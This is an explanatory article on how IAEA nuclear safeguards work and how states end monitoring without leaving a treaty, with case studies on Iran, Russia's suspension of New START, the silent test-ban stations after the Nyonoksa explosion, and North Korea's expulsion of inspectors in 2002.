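# Expelling inspectors and removing monitoring equipment: where enforcement by consent ends

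## How nuclear monitoring works and where it needs the host's consent

Nuclear monitoring means checking, from outside a country's government, that its reactors, fuel plants and stores of uranium and plutonium are not feeding a weapons programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, does most of this work, mostly under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check. The system of accounts, inspections, seals and cameras is usually called "safeguards", and according to Nuclear Engineering International, the agency applied them in 190 states in 2024.

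Nearly all nuclear monitoring happens on the territory of the state being inspected, the host state, which can stop it. North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002 and again in 2009. Iran has kept them out of its bombed nuclear sites since June 2025 while remaining a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### What a state signs

The NPT contains few rules on inspection. It requires each party without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement, a separate contract with the IAEA. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the template for these contracts. Under it, the state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, anywhere on its territory or under its control. The state must keep national accounts of that material, report changes in its holdings, provide design information on its plants, and let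 inspectors in. The agency must protect commercial secrets, avoid interfering with plant operations, and keep routine inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards.

The stated objective of monitoring is "timely detection" of a diversion of nuclear material, along with deterrence through the risk of early detection. Inspectors are not responsible for physically preventing a diversion. They may not operate anything in a plant or give orders to its staff, so if they want a container moved, they have to ask the operator.

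The agency measures detection against the "significant quantity", which its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) defines as roughly the amount of material at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235. Enrichment raises that share, and uranium counts as highly enriched from 20% upwards. Because the 25 kg refers to the isotope alone, it corresponds to about 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, or under 28 kg at 90%. The significant quantity includes an allowance for losses in manufacture, so it is a planning figure rather than a critical mass.

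### One store, step by step

Suppose a locked room contains 40 cans of uranium oxide, each holding 2 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. Together they hold 80 kg of uranium, of which 48 kg is uranium-235, a little under two significant quantities. Someone who wanted one significant quantity would have to take 21 cans.

The host state first gives the agency the design of the store, including its layout and how material enters and leaves, and lists the cans in an initial report on all its nuclear material. After that, it must report any change within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change happened.

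Until inspectors visit, the agency has only the state's account of what is in the room. The inspectors count the cans against the list and check the contents with their own instruments, such as a detector that picks up gamma rays through the wall of the can. They may also take samples to a laboratory.

Before they leave, the inspectors put a seal on the door or on the cans. The seal is tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves a trace an inspector can find. The simple kind is a loop of wire or optical fibre that ends in a small body with a unique number and markings. An electronic kind monitors its own fibre loop and logs every opening. Both kinds are easy to break. In 2002, North Korea removed such seals from a pond of about 8,000 spent fuel rods at Yongbyon (IAEA 2002).

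A camera covers the door during the weeks when no inspector is there. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading its data, and authentication lets the agency confirm that the pictures come from that camera. If the host state agrees, the system also sends its data to the agency remotely; otherwise, inspectors collect the recordings on their next visit.

Inspectors may not return for some time. The template measures uranium in "effective kilograms", its weight multiplied by the square of its enrichment. This store holds 28.8 effective kilograms, so it can be inspected more often than a facility with less than 5, which gets at most one routine inspection a year. But routine inspections of a sealed store are limited to 50 person-days a year. The state is entitled to 24 hours' notice, although the agency may make some visits unannounced. How often inspectors should come depends on how quickly the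 material could be made into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates that this would take one to three weeks for oxide like this if everything else is ready, compared with three to twelve months for uranium enriched to less than 20%.

During the visit the inspector checks the seal, goes through the camera's pictures and counts the cans, with an official of the state alongside if the state wants one there. The last step is bookkeeping. The inspector compares the operator's records, the state's reports and the agency's own measurements, and the agency works out one figure for the period:

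material unaccounted for = (opening inventory + receipts − shipments) − closing inventory as measured

For 40 sealed cans, the difference between the material recorded and the material found should be zero. In a plant that handles uranium as powder, liquid or gas, it is seldom exactly zero because every measurement carries some error, so inspectors have to decide whether the difference is larger than those errors can explain.

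Suppose the inspectors measured the cans in March and came back in June. If the March seal is intact and the camera's record has no gaps, the March measurement still holds and nobody needs to repeat it. The agency calls this unbroken record of where nuclear material or equipment has been "continuity of knowledge". If the seal is broken and the camera wasn't working for three weeks in April, the measurement shows only what was in the cans in March.

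A broken seal does not prove theft, since seals can also break by accident, so the agency settles such cases by measuring again. In this store that works, provided the cans are still there and the state lets somebody in. Continuity is much harder to restore for things that a state is still producing. If there is a gap in the filming of a workshop that makes centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, no measurement there will show how many it made during the gap. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said in June 2022, when Iran was removing cameras from such places, that without them the state of the programme would be "anybody's guess". *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"*, from the United States Institute of Peace, includes the transcript.

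### What the Additional Protocol adds

Every step so far began with a store that the state had declared, which can leave out a great deal. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a large secret weapons programme in Iraq that the IAEA's annual visits to declared facilities had almost entirely missed, according to Kerr and Nikitin (2017), writing for the US Congressional Research Service. In 1997 the agency's members adopted a model Additional Protocol, a second agreement that a state can choose to add to its safeguards agreement.

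The Centre for International Law's *1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement* (1998), the version for the European Union's states without nuclear weapons, illustrates the extra reach. The state describes every building on its nuclear sites and declares its uranium mines, exports of certain equipment, fuel-cycle research even if it involves no nuclear material, and plans for the next ten years. Inspectors may go to any place on a site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They may wipe surfaces for particles of uranium or plutonium, which can reveal work that stopped long ago. They may also ask to take such samples at locations the state never declared.

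Even under the protocol, the agency may not check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and it must give its reasons for a visit in writing. A state that is "unable" to open an undeclared location can offer samples from a neighbouring location or some other substitute. The basic safeguards agreement allows "special inspections" beyond the declared sites, but the agency must consult the state first and gets the additional access "in agreement with the State". If the two disagree, the matter goes to the agency's governing board.

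### Who judges and who can punish

Monitoring means gathering facts by counting cans, reading seals and watching recordings. Verification means judging whether those facts fit what the state has declared and promised, and enforcement means imposing consequences when they do not. The IAEA has the powers to monitor and to verify, but it can do little to enforce beyond reporting non-compliance and withdrawing its own help. Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat reviewed the formal sanctions behind safeguards and found that the agency's own go no further than suspending, ending or taking back nuclear assistance. Losing that assistance is a weak threat to a country that builds its own centrifuges.

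The IAEA's Board of Governors makes the final judgement on whether a state has complied. The Board has 35 member states and usually meets five times a year. It also approves safeguards agreements and supervises how the agency applies them, according to NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (2024). Inspectors report a suspected violation to the director general, who passes it to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it should call on the state to correct it and must report the case to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council, according to Fisher's (2023) summary of the agency's statute.

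A safeguards agreement also lets the Board report a state on the less demanding ground that the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". If a state shuts monitoring down, the Board can therefore report it without proof that material went missing. The Board's June 2025 resolution on Iran used both grounds, finding Iran in non-compliance and adding that the agency could not verify the absence of diversion, according to a BBC report carried by the Saudi Gazette.

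The Board's members are governments, and they can take months to refer a finding of non-compliance to the Security Council. The finding and the referral can be separate votes, as MyJoyOnline noted. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and referred it in February 2006. After the June 2025 finding, the Board took longer, referring Iran on 9 September 2026. This was the first referral for Iran in 20 years, according to *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026). It passed by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against it, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

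The Security Council is the only body in this chain that can bind states that have not agreed to a measure. Under Article 41 of the UN Charter, it can order economic sanctions and other steps short of force. It invoked that article in its resolution on the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran had accepted monitoring beyond its safeguards agreement; the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints the text. But a report from the Board does not oblige the Council to act, and any of the Council's five permanent members, including Russia and China, can veto a sanctions resolution.

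### Three kinds of consent

The evidence that the Board and the Council act on comes largely from inside the host state. Consent-based enforcement here means enforcement whose inspectors, equipment and data flows work only while the host state allows them to. "Consent" in that definition covers several things that are easy to confuse.

Treaty consent is a state's decision to be bound at all. A state gives it once, by joining the NPT and signing a safeguards agreement, which stays in force for as long as the state is a party to the NPT. To take this consent back lawfully, the state has to withdraw from the NPT through the treaty's notice procedure.

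The state must consent to access repeatedly. The director general proposes each inspector by name, and the state has 30 days to say whether it accepts. It may also object later to an inspector it has accepted. It issues the visas, receives notice of each visit and lets the inspectors in. The state may reject a particular inspector, but it is legally bound to take the steps inspectors need to do their work, and repeated refusals that obstruct inspections go to the Board. The Board can condemn the refusals, but it cannot issue visas itself.

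Equipment consent covers the hardware that stays in place after inspectors leave. The IAEA's template lets the agency install cameras and apply seals "if so agreed" in the technical arrangements it negotiates with the state. The cameras then need electricity and an unobstructed view every day, in a building the agency does not run. Their recordings stay in the host country until an inspector collects them or a permitted data link transmits them. USIP notes that from February 2021 Iran withheld the footage from its declared nuclear sites. Encryption protects a recording from being read or forged, but it does not get the recording out of the country.

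A state can withdraw its consent to inspectors' access or to monitoring equipment at any time and still remain a party to the NPT. Its safeguards agreement also stays in force, even if no inspector can get in and no camera is running. Whether the state has broken that agreement depends partly on which commitment covered the equipment. The 27 cameras that Iran removed in June 2022 were covered by the 2015 nuclear deal, which the United States had left in 2018. Iran left in place about 40 others that were covered by its safeguards agreement, which World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* counts separately.

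## Ways to end monitoring without leaving the treaty

Under Article X of the NPT, a state may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject matter have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to every other party and the UN Security Council, and the notice must describe those events. The drafters started from the 1963 treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. Hansard (1963), the record of the British Parliament, reproduces that treaty's withdrawal clause, which required only three months' notice to the other parties. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) compared the two texts and found that the NPT's drafters had added the notice to the Security Council and the statement of reasons.

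Lawyers differ over how much these conditions restrain a party. Joyner (2012), who asked whether Iran could leave, counts the NPT among the treaties that expressly let a party end its obligations on its own. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), who had helped negotiate the treaty for the United States and the Soviet Union, call the right to withdraw "qualified". Bunn and Rhinelander (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*, likewise argue that it is not unconditional. The two positions are closer than they sound. Under Article X, the party alone decides whether its supreme interests are in danger, but it must give its reasons and wait three months.

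The state's duties continue during those months. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how states make and end treaties, releases a withdrawing state only from the date its withdrawal takes effect. Until then, inspectors keep their right of access, and the Security Council can negotiate, threaten or prepare sanctions. The state can also revoke its notice at any time before the withdrawal takes effect, under Article 68 of the convention.

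The three-month notice period is long compared with the one to three weeks that the IAEA estimates a state would need to turn highly enriched oxide into bomb parts. But a state that used the notice period for this work would have to remove the oxide from a store that inspectors were still visiting. The notice period is therefore most useful if monitoring continues until the last day.

### Seven forms of partial exit

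A partial exit ends some or all monitoring while the state remains a party to the treaty. The state does not have to give three months' notice or explain its decision to the Security Council.

Treaty law leaves a state little room to end monitoring while remaining in the treaty. Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention, a state may exercise a right to withdraw from or suspend a treaty only for the whole treaty, unless the treaty provides otherwise or the parties agree. The duty to have a safeguards agreement comes from the NPT itself, in Article III of UNODA's *Text of the Treaty*, so a state cannot lawfully drop the agreement and keep the treaty. It can still take practical steps to end monitoring, and the legality of each step depends on the commitment it affects. The table uses the three kinds of consent described earlier: to the treaty, to access and to equipment.

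| Form | What the host state does | Consent it withdraws | Breach of an obligation? | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending "voluntary" measures | Stops monitoring that its safeguards agreement does not require | Equipment, access or both | Not of the safeguards agreement, but perhaps of another deal | Easy to restart, but the gap in the record remains |
| Refusing particular inspectors | Rejects named people, or a whole nationality, while admitting others | Access | Usually not for one person; yes once refusals obstruct inspections | Easy: accept the names |
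| Refusing particular places | Admits inspectors to the country but not to certain sites | Access | Yes, at any site the agreement opens to them, unless an exemption applies | Easy to open the site, but inspectors may have to measure everything again |
| Keeping the recordings | Leaves the cameras running and holds on to their data | Equipment | Depends on which agreement covers the cameras | Complete, if the state hands over intact recordings |
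| Suspending cooperation by domestic law | Forbids its officials to work with inspectors, or sets conditions | Access and equipment | Yes, wherever the treaty requires that cooperation | Slow: needs a new law or a decision under the old one |
| Silent station | Lets the data stop and reports a technical fault | Equipment | Yes, if a binding treaty requires the data and the fault is an invention | Easy, and stored data can follow later |
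| Withdrawal announced, then paused | Gives notice and halts it before it takes effect | Treaty consent, which is now in doubt | Not while the state performs its duties | Easy on paper: revoke the notice |

The word "voluntary" covers several situations. A state may never have owed the measure to anyone. It may have owed it under a deal that it now considers dead, which was Iran's position on the 27 cameras it removed in 2022. Or it may have been applying an agreement provisionally, before ratifying it. For that last case, Article 25 of the Vienna Convention has a default rule: provisional application ends when the state notifies the others that it does not intend to become a party. A state that simply stops, while still describing itself as a future party, has not met that condition. (The convention covers treaties between states, so it applies to agreements with the IAEA only by analogy.)

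Refusing inspectors is the easiest method to defend legally, because a safeguards agreement lets the state object to any individual inspector. This makes it hard to tell when ordinary vetting has become obstruction. Obstruction is easier to recognize when a state bans a whole nationality, as Iraq did when it refused American inspectors in 1997, because the ban has nothing to do with the individuals. A treaty can also limit the grounds for objecting. New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, let a party object to a listed inspector only on grounds such as a criminal indictment, a conviction or an earlier expulsion.

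Withholding the recordings from inspectors does the least lasting damage, at least at first. If the cameras keep filming and the state later hands everything over, inspectors can restore continuity of knowledge for the whole period. Authentication can't prevent recordings from being lost or erased, so the outcome depends on how carefully the state stores evidence that may be used against it.

A domestic law, such as the one Iran adopted in 2025 to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, does not change the state's obligations to other countries. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars a party from invoking its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. The domestic law does mean that an official who wants to readmit inspectors needs someone else's permission, and the government can cite that requirement in negotiations.

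The convention provides for revoking a notice of withdrawal, but it has no rule on pausing one. If a pause counts as a revocation, a state that later decides to leave after all must give a fresh three months' notice. If the pause only suspends the notice period, the state has to wait only the days that were left. North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2011), and paused its withdrawal shortly before it was due to take effect.

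### Russia closes its bases, then suspends New START

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year. The two countries inspected each other directly, without an agency, so each served as host state to the other's inspectors. By February 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a note in an American journal of international law. None took place after March 2020, when both governments halted inspections because of the pandemic. In June 2022 the United States declined to renew the pause.

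On 8 August 2022 the United States gave notice of an inspection, and Russia exempted all its inspectable facilities. The journal note dates the exemption to 9 August, but Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022), dated 8 August, reports that Russia had notified the United States that day.

The ministry relied on a clause in the treaty's protocol that allows temporary exemptions "in exceptional cases, and for purposes not inconsistent with the Treaty". It argued that inspections had become one-sided because Western countries had closed their airspace to Russian aircraft and transit states had tightened their visa rules, while American inspectors faced no such obstacles. It also cited the pandemic, with more than 120,000 new cases a day in the United States. The ministry called the exemption temporary and promised to cancel it "immediately"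 once the two sides had solved these problems.

In the table's terms, this was a refusal of particular places, extended to every place. Whether it broke the treaty depends on the exemption clause. In 2010 the United States understood the clause to cover cases such as an air base busy with a military operation or a facility damaged by a natural disaster. In January 2023 the State Department said Russia's use of the clause was invalid because the clause concerned specific conditions at specific facilities and Russia had cited none. The department also denied that anything prevented Russian inspectors from travelling.

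Even if Russia was right about the flights and visas, the clause did not fit its complaint. Russia objected to limits on its own right to inspect, but responded by withholding the other side's right. Closed airspace may stop a Russian team from reaching a base in Montana, but it does not make a missile base in Russia less able to host inspectors.

The treaty had a forum for such complaints, the Bilateral Consultative Commission. Russia postponed the commission's November 2022 session four days before it was due, blaming the state of relations with Washington, and then refused to set a new date. *The United States Accuses Russia* lists this as the second breach the State Department found in January 2023, after the refusal of inspections.

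Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty, but stressed that it was not withdrawing. The US State Department (2025) dates the suspension to 28 February. Russia stopped the twice-yearly exchange of data on its forces and most other notifications, but promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits and to keep announcing missile launches.

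### Whether treaty law allowed the suspension

Article 42 of the Vienna Convention permits a state to suspend a treaty only as the treaty or the convention allows. The United States has never ratified the convention, so its articles matter in this dispute as evidence of customary law, which binds both countries.

Article XIV of New START, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, allows withdrawal on three months' notice, in nearly the same words as the NPT, but does not provide for suspension or any other step short of withdrawal. Parsie (2024) reports in *Has New START Reached a Dead End?* that Rose Gottemoeller and Marshall Brown, who negotiated the treaty, pointed this out. The United States could have agreed to a suspension but did not. Russia therefore needed a ground in general treaty law, and it claimed two.

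One ground was material breach. Article 60 allows a party to a bilateral treaty to suspend it in whole or in part if the other party commits a material breach. A breach is material if it repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its object or purpose. The Russian Foreign Ministry accused the United States of substantially violating the limits on weapons and of impairing verification through its sanctions. An actual violation of the limits would probably be material, since those limits were the point of the treaty. The United States published a rebuttal of each accusation. No court or arbitrator ruled on the dispute, so this half of Russia's case depends on contested facts.

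The United States could also have invoked Article 60 against Russia and suspended the treaty itself. Inspections were the treaty's main means of checking warhead numbers on individual missiles, and a state that closes every site to them has arguably violated an essential provision. The United States instead chose countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps that a state may take in response to a breach if they are proportionate and reversible. In March 2023 it withheld its own data update, and in June it stopped its day-to-day notifications. The State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) called the Russian suspension "legally invalid" and said Russia was still bound by all its obligations.

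Russia's other ground was a fundamental change of circumstances. It argued that the United States now sought Russia's "strategic defeat" in Ukraine, contrary to the principles in the treaty's preamble. Article 62 requires that the parties did not foresee the change, that the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and that the change radically transforms the extent of the obligations still to be performed.

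Russia has some case on the first two conditions. The preamble mentions mutual trust and "indivisible security", although rivals who sign a nuclear arms treaty presumably expect some hostility. The claim fails on the last condition because American weapons for Ukraine did not change the number of warheads Russia could deploy or the number of inspections it had to accept. According to Parsie, Gottemoeller and Brown reached the same conclusion.

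A state also cannot invoke a change that results from its own breach of an international obligation owed to the other party. The American policy that Russia complained of was a response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. If the invasion broke the UN Charter, which binds both states, Russia cannot invoke that policy.

Russia's procedure is also open to objection. Article 65 requires a state to notify the other party of the measure it proposes and its reasons, then wait at least three months except in cases of "special urgency". If the other party objects, the two must seek a settlement. Russia waited one week. This objection is weaker than the others because the waiting period is less certain to be customary law than the rules on breach and changed circumstances.

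Russia's claim of changed circumstances therefore does not meet the test, and its claim of material breach would meet it only if its accusations against the United States were true. A valid suspension would have released Russia from all its duties under the treaty, so its promise to respect the warhead limits would have been only a political pledge. In the American view, the limits remained legally binding throughout.

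### The stations that went silent

An explosion on 8 August 2019 at a naval test site near Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels nearby. The monitoring system that might have shown what radioactive material had escaped was built to detect nuclear explosions. Its stations around the world send data to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna. Some of these stations, including several in Russia, filter the air for radioactive particles.

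The two stations nearest the explosion, Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting on 10 August. The Fiji Times reported that Russian officials blamed "communication and network issues". Two more stations, Bilibino and Zalesovo, stopped on 13 August. Lassina Zerbo, the head of the CTBTO, published a simulation of where the wind would have carried a radioactive plume. In the simulation, the plume reached Dubna on 10 August, Kirov on the 11th and Zalesovo on the 13th. Bilibino, in the far east of Siberia, was outside the area mapped.

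Arms Control Wonk's *the Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019) considered whether the stations could have failed by chance. If, for illustration, each station is out of action one day in twenty and failures are independent, the chance that four particular stations are all down on the same day is one in 160,000. But the failures may not be independent, because a fault in a shared network can take several stations down at once, and Russia reported a network fault. The dates are harder to explain with a network fault, because the stations stopped in two steps, and three of the four stopped close to the date the plume was expected to arrive.

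Anne Pellegrino of the James Martin Center told the German broadcaster DW that the stations had probably kept recording without sending the results. The Moscow Times (2019) reported that Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association thought Russia wanted to hide technical details of a missile engine, and called this "not a legitimate reason" to cut the data. The Kremlin said there was nothing to worry about, according to Reuters' *Kremlin says no cause for alarm after nuclear sensors go offline* (2019). The suspicion of tampering is well founded, but nobody outside Russia has proved it.

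Proof would not have established a breach of the test-ban treaty either. Russia had ratified it in 2000 (and revoked the ratification in 2023), but the treaty has never entered into force because other states that must ratify it have not done so. Host states therefore run their stations by choice. By 20 August Zerbo had announced that Bilibino and Peleduy, a station missing from the first reports, were operating again and sending the missing data.

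Russia thus withheld data for several days with almost no consequences. Because it never said that it had withdrawn its consent, the other states had no refusal to object to. An open refusal, as in New START, at least gives them a date and a stated reason to dispute.

### Loophole or safety valve

Parsie argues that Russia suspended New START to keep the treaty's benefits without its burdens. In his view, Russia preserved the legal relationship and tied its own compliance to American concessions to gain leverage over American policy on Ukraine. Withdrawal would have ended both the treaty and that leverage in three months. Russia's statements support his reading. In August 2022 it promised to readmit inspectors once the practical problems were solved. By 8 February 2023 its Foreign Ministry was rejecting any concession on compliance until Washington reviewed its "hostile policy", according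 to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*.

A party to the NPT has even more to gain from staying. It can keep claiming the treaty's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and it avoids giving the Security Council a notice of withdrawal that would alarm other states. The other parties' legal options are clumsy. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, they can collectively suspend a multilateral treaty towards a state in material breach only if they all agree. A specially affected state can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender, but for a worried neighbour that would mean loosening its own promise not to build a bomb.

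The opposite reading is that partial exit works as a safety valve. A government that feels attacked or cheated can protest by shutting out inspectors while staying close enough to the treaty to come back. Parts of treaty law also favor return. A state may revoke a withdrawal notice before it takes effect, and Article 72 obliges the parties to a suspended treaty to avoid acts that would obstruct its resumption. American officials followed this reasoning in 2023 when they chose reversible countermeasures and, in May, voluntarily published the force data they had been withholding.

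New START gives this reading some support. If Russia had withdrawn in February 2023, the warhead limits would have lapsed that spring. Russia stayed in the treaty, and the State Department judged, without inspections to rely on, that it had probably kept within the limit on deployed warheads during 2023. But the inspectors never returned. The State Department found Russia still in violation at the end of 2024, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, the date that TASS, the Russian state news agency, gives for the end of the treaty's one permitted extension.

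The silent stations recovered much faster. Once the plume had passed, Russia had little reason to keep them off, and they could send stored data to fill the gap. In New START, Russia made its return depend on a change in American policy that it was unlikely to get. A partial exit is most plausible as a safety valve when its cause is short-lived and the missing record can be recovered. A state that shuts inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops for a year meets neither condition, and it has no recording to hand over of the machines it built in the meantime.

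When a state ends monitoring without leaving the treaty, other countries also lose the warning that Article X provides. A withdrawal notice goes to the Security Council on the first day. Iran sent no such notice when inspectors lost access to its bombed sites in June 2025, and the IAEA's Board took more than 14 months to refer it to the Council.

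## North Korea, 1993 to 2009

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement under the treaty did not take effect until April 1992. That May it gave the IAEA a first inventory of its nuclear material, and inspectors began checking the inventory at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear site. The two most important plants there were a small 5-megawatt reactor and a reprocessing plant, which North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory. The reactor ran on natural uranium and produced plutonium in its fuel, and the reprocessing plant could separate that plutonium from the spent fuel.

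### The first notice of withdrawal

North Korea declared some separated plutonium and said all of it came from a single run of the reprocessing plant in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste from making it. If both came from the same run on the same fuel, their compositions should have matched, but they didn't. The IAEA could not rule out that North Korea had grams to kilograms more plutonium than it had declared, according to the agency's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

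The agency wanted samples from two sites at Yongbyon that it believed were connected with nuclear waste. Its officials had briefly visited one of them in September 1992 and seen a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that the building also had a level below ground. On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, then the director general, formally requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and that the agency had used information from a third party. In March it added that the country was in a "state of semi-war" because the United States and South Korea had resumed the joint military exercise Team Spirit.

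On 12 March North Korea told the president of the Security Council that it was withdrawing from the NPT, citing the exercise and the demand for a special inspection. Blix wrote back the same day that the safeguards agreement stayed in force until the withdrawal took effect. Four days later North Korea replied that it could not receive the inspection teams.

The three months' notice therefore did not get inspectors into the two sites, but it gave governments time to act. The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April, and in May the Security Council called on it to reconsider. In a joint statement with the United States on 11 June, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, North Korea suspended it for as long as it considered necessary. The IAEA's *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée* (2011) quotes the statement.

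North Korea then let inspectors service their cameras and seals but do little else. In May 1994 it began unloading the reactor's fuel without allowing the measurements that would have shown the history of the core. North Korea claimed that this was the reactor's first core. If it was not, earlier fuel could have supplied the undeclared plutonium. In June the Board suspended its non-medical aid to North Korea, and within days North Korea withdrew from the IAEA. The agency held that the safeguards agreement was still in force. North Korea claimed a special position in which it no longer had to let inspectors do their work under that agreement, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*.

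### Eight years of the freeze

The Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed on 21 October 1994, ended that crisis. North Korea promised to freeze and eventually dismantle the 5-megawatt reactor, its fuel plant, the reprocessing plant and two larger reactors under construction. In return, the United States agreed to arrange for new power reactors of a different type, and for heavy fuel oil in the meantime. The Security Council asked the IAEA to monitor the freeze.

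The inspectors at Yongbyon now monitored the five frozen installations to confirm that nothing was running or being built. They also inspected four other facilities, including a research reactor and a store of fuel rods, under the safeguards agreement. The agency regarded the freeze work as part of what that agreement already required, but North Korea disagreed and treated the two separately in practice. It accepted seals and cameras at the frozen plants but refused samples and some measurements, and it sent the agency no accounting reports for those plants.

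This kept the plants shut for eight years. Inspectors lived in a simple guesthouse and typically came in pairs for two weeks. They gave notice of most visits the evening before and carried out surprise inspections within an hour. But the question from 1992 stayed open. Seventeen rounds of technical talks made no progress on the key issues, and in 2000 the agency estimated that it would need three to four years to verify the original inventory. The Agreed Framework required North Korea to comply fully with its safeguards agreement before the first key nuclear components for the new reactors arrived, which was scheduled for mid-2005.

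### December 2002

In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium. North Korea has several times denied making this admission, according to Kerr's *North Korea Chronology*. The consortium building the new reactors suspended the fuel oil shipments. On 29 November the IAEA's Board passed a resolution demanding that North Korea explain the programme, and North Korea rejected it.

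Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix, described the following weeks in a report to the Board, the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002):

- **12 December.** North Korea announces that it is lifting the freeze. It asks the agency to remove the seals and cameras from all its nuclear facilities and adds that it will otherwise act alone. ElBaradei urges it to leave the equipment in place and proposes a meeting of technical experts.
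- **14 December.** North Korea writes that the freeze is not a matter for discussion with the IAEA and asks the inspectors to come and collect their seals and cameras. ElBaradei takes note of the decision to restart the plants and asks for time to work out which equipment has to stay.
- **21 December.** North Korea cuts most of the seals at the 5-megawatt reactor and disables the cameras. It also removes the equipment guarding 20 damaged spent fuel rods. The agency sends a list of the equipment that the safeguards agreement requires, which North Korea ignores.
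- **22 December.** North Korea cuts every seal and disables every camera at the reactor's storage pond, which holds more than 8,000 spent fuel rods.
- **23 December.** At the fuel plant, it cuts the seals on equipment and on large quantities of nuclear scrap.
- **23 and 24 December.** It does the same at the reprocessing plant, where the seals and cameras had covered a small amount of plutonium powder and some plutonium in waste tanks. It tells the inspectors that the reactor will restart within one to two months.
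- **26 December.** The agency asks to reinstall the equipment and gets no answer.
- **27 December.** North Korea orders the inspectors to leave. ElBaradei replies that the safeguards agreement requires their presence.
- **28 December.** North Korean officials tell the inspectors that they have received ElBaradei's letter and that "there would be no response to it".
- **31 December.** The last two inspectors leave the country.

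The agency's later fact sheet dates the cutting of the first seals to 22 December, but ElBaradei's report and the press release IAEA (2002) both give 21 December.

The inspectors watched much of this happen. Yousry Abushady, who ran the IAEA's North Korean inspections, recalled that the authorities covered all the cameras and turned them to the wall. About a hundred North Korean officials and staff watched the dismantling. The agency reported in January 2003 that the inspectors had brought home all the metal seals the North Koreans had cut, along with the video cards and tapes from 15 cameras.

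The camera recordings were worth saving because they could show what had happened in front of each camera until someone covered it, but they could not show where the spent fuel went afterwards. ElBaradei told the Board that to restore continuity of knowledge, the agency needed North Korea's permission to reinstall its equipment and measure the material again.

The rods in the pond were the most urgent concern. Experts thought their plutonium could make four or five weapons within months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Orders Ouster of Nuclear Inspectors*. North Korea said it needed the restart for electricity after the loss of the fuel oil, which American officials disputed. It also complained that President Bush had labelled it part of an "axis of evil". The 5-megawatt reactor could produce enough plutonium for about one bomb a year, according to a congressional estimate that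 Kerr cites.

North Korea argued that the freeze was legally based on its agreement with the United States, not on any agreement with the IAEA. It wrote on 27 December that the inspectors' mission had "automatically come to its end" once it lifted the freeze. Its argument was reasonable as far as the freeze itself was concerned, because a safeguards agreement does not forbid a state to run a reactor or separate plutonium, provided inspectors can verify the material. ElBaradei largely accepted this on 14 December, when he offered to switch from monitoring the freeze to applying ordinary safeguards.

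But the argument doesn't apply to the spent fuel. The safeguards agreement covered those rods whether the reactor was frozen or running, and the agency had told North Korea which seals it needed to safeguard them. The argument also doesn't justify expelling the inspectors, because they also worked at the four facilities that the freeze had never covered. If North Korea had ended only its arrangement with the United States, inspectors would still have been at the research reactor in January.

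### A withdrawal on one day's notice

On 10 January 2003 North Korea wrote to the Security Council's president and to ElBaradei that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day. It had first given notice in March 1993 and suspended the withdrawal with one day of the three-month notice period left, and it argued that it only had to serve that remaining day.

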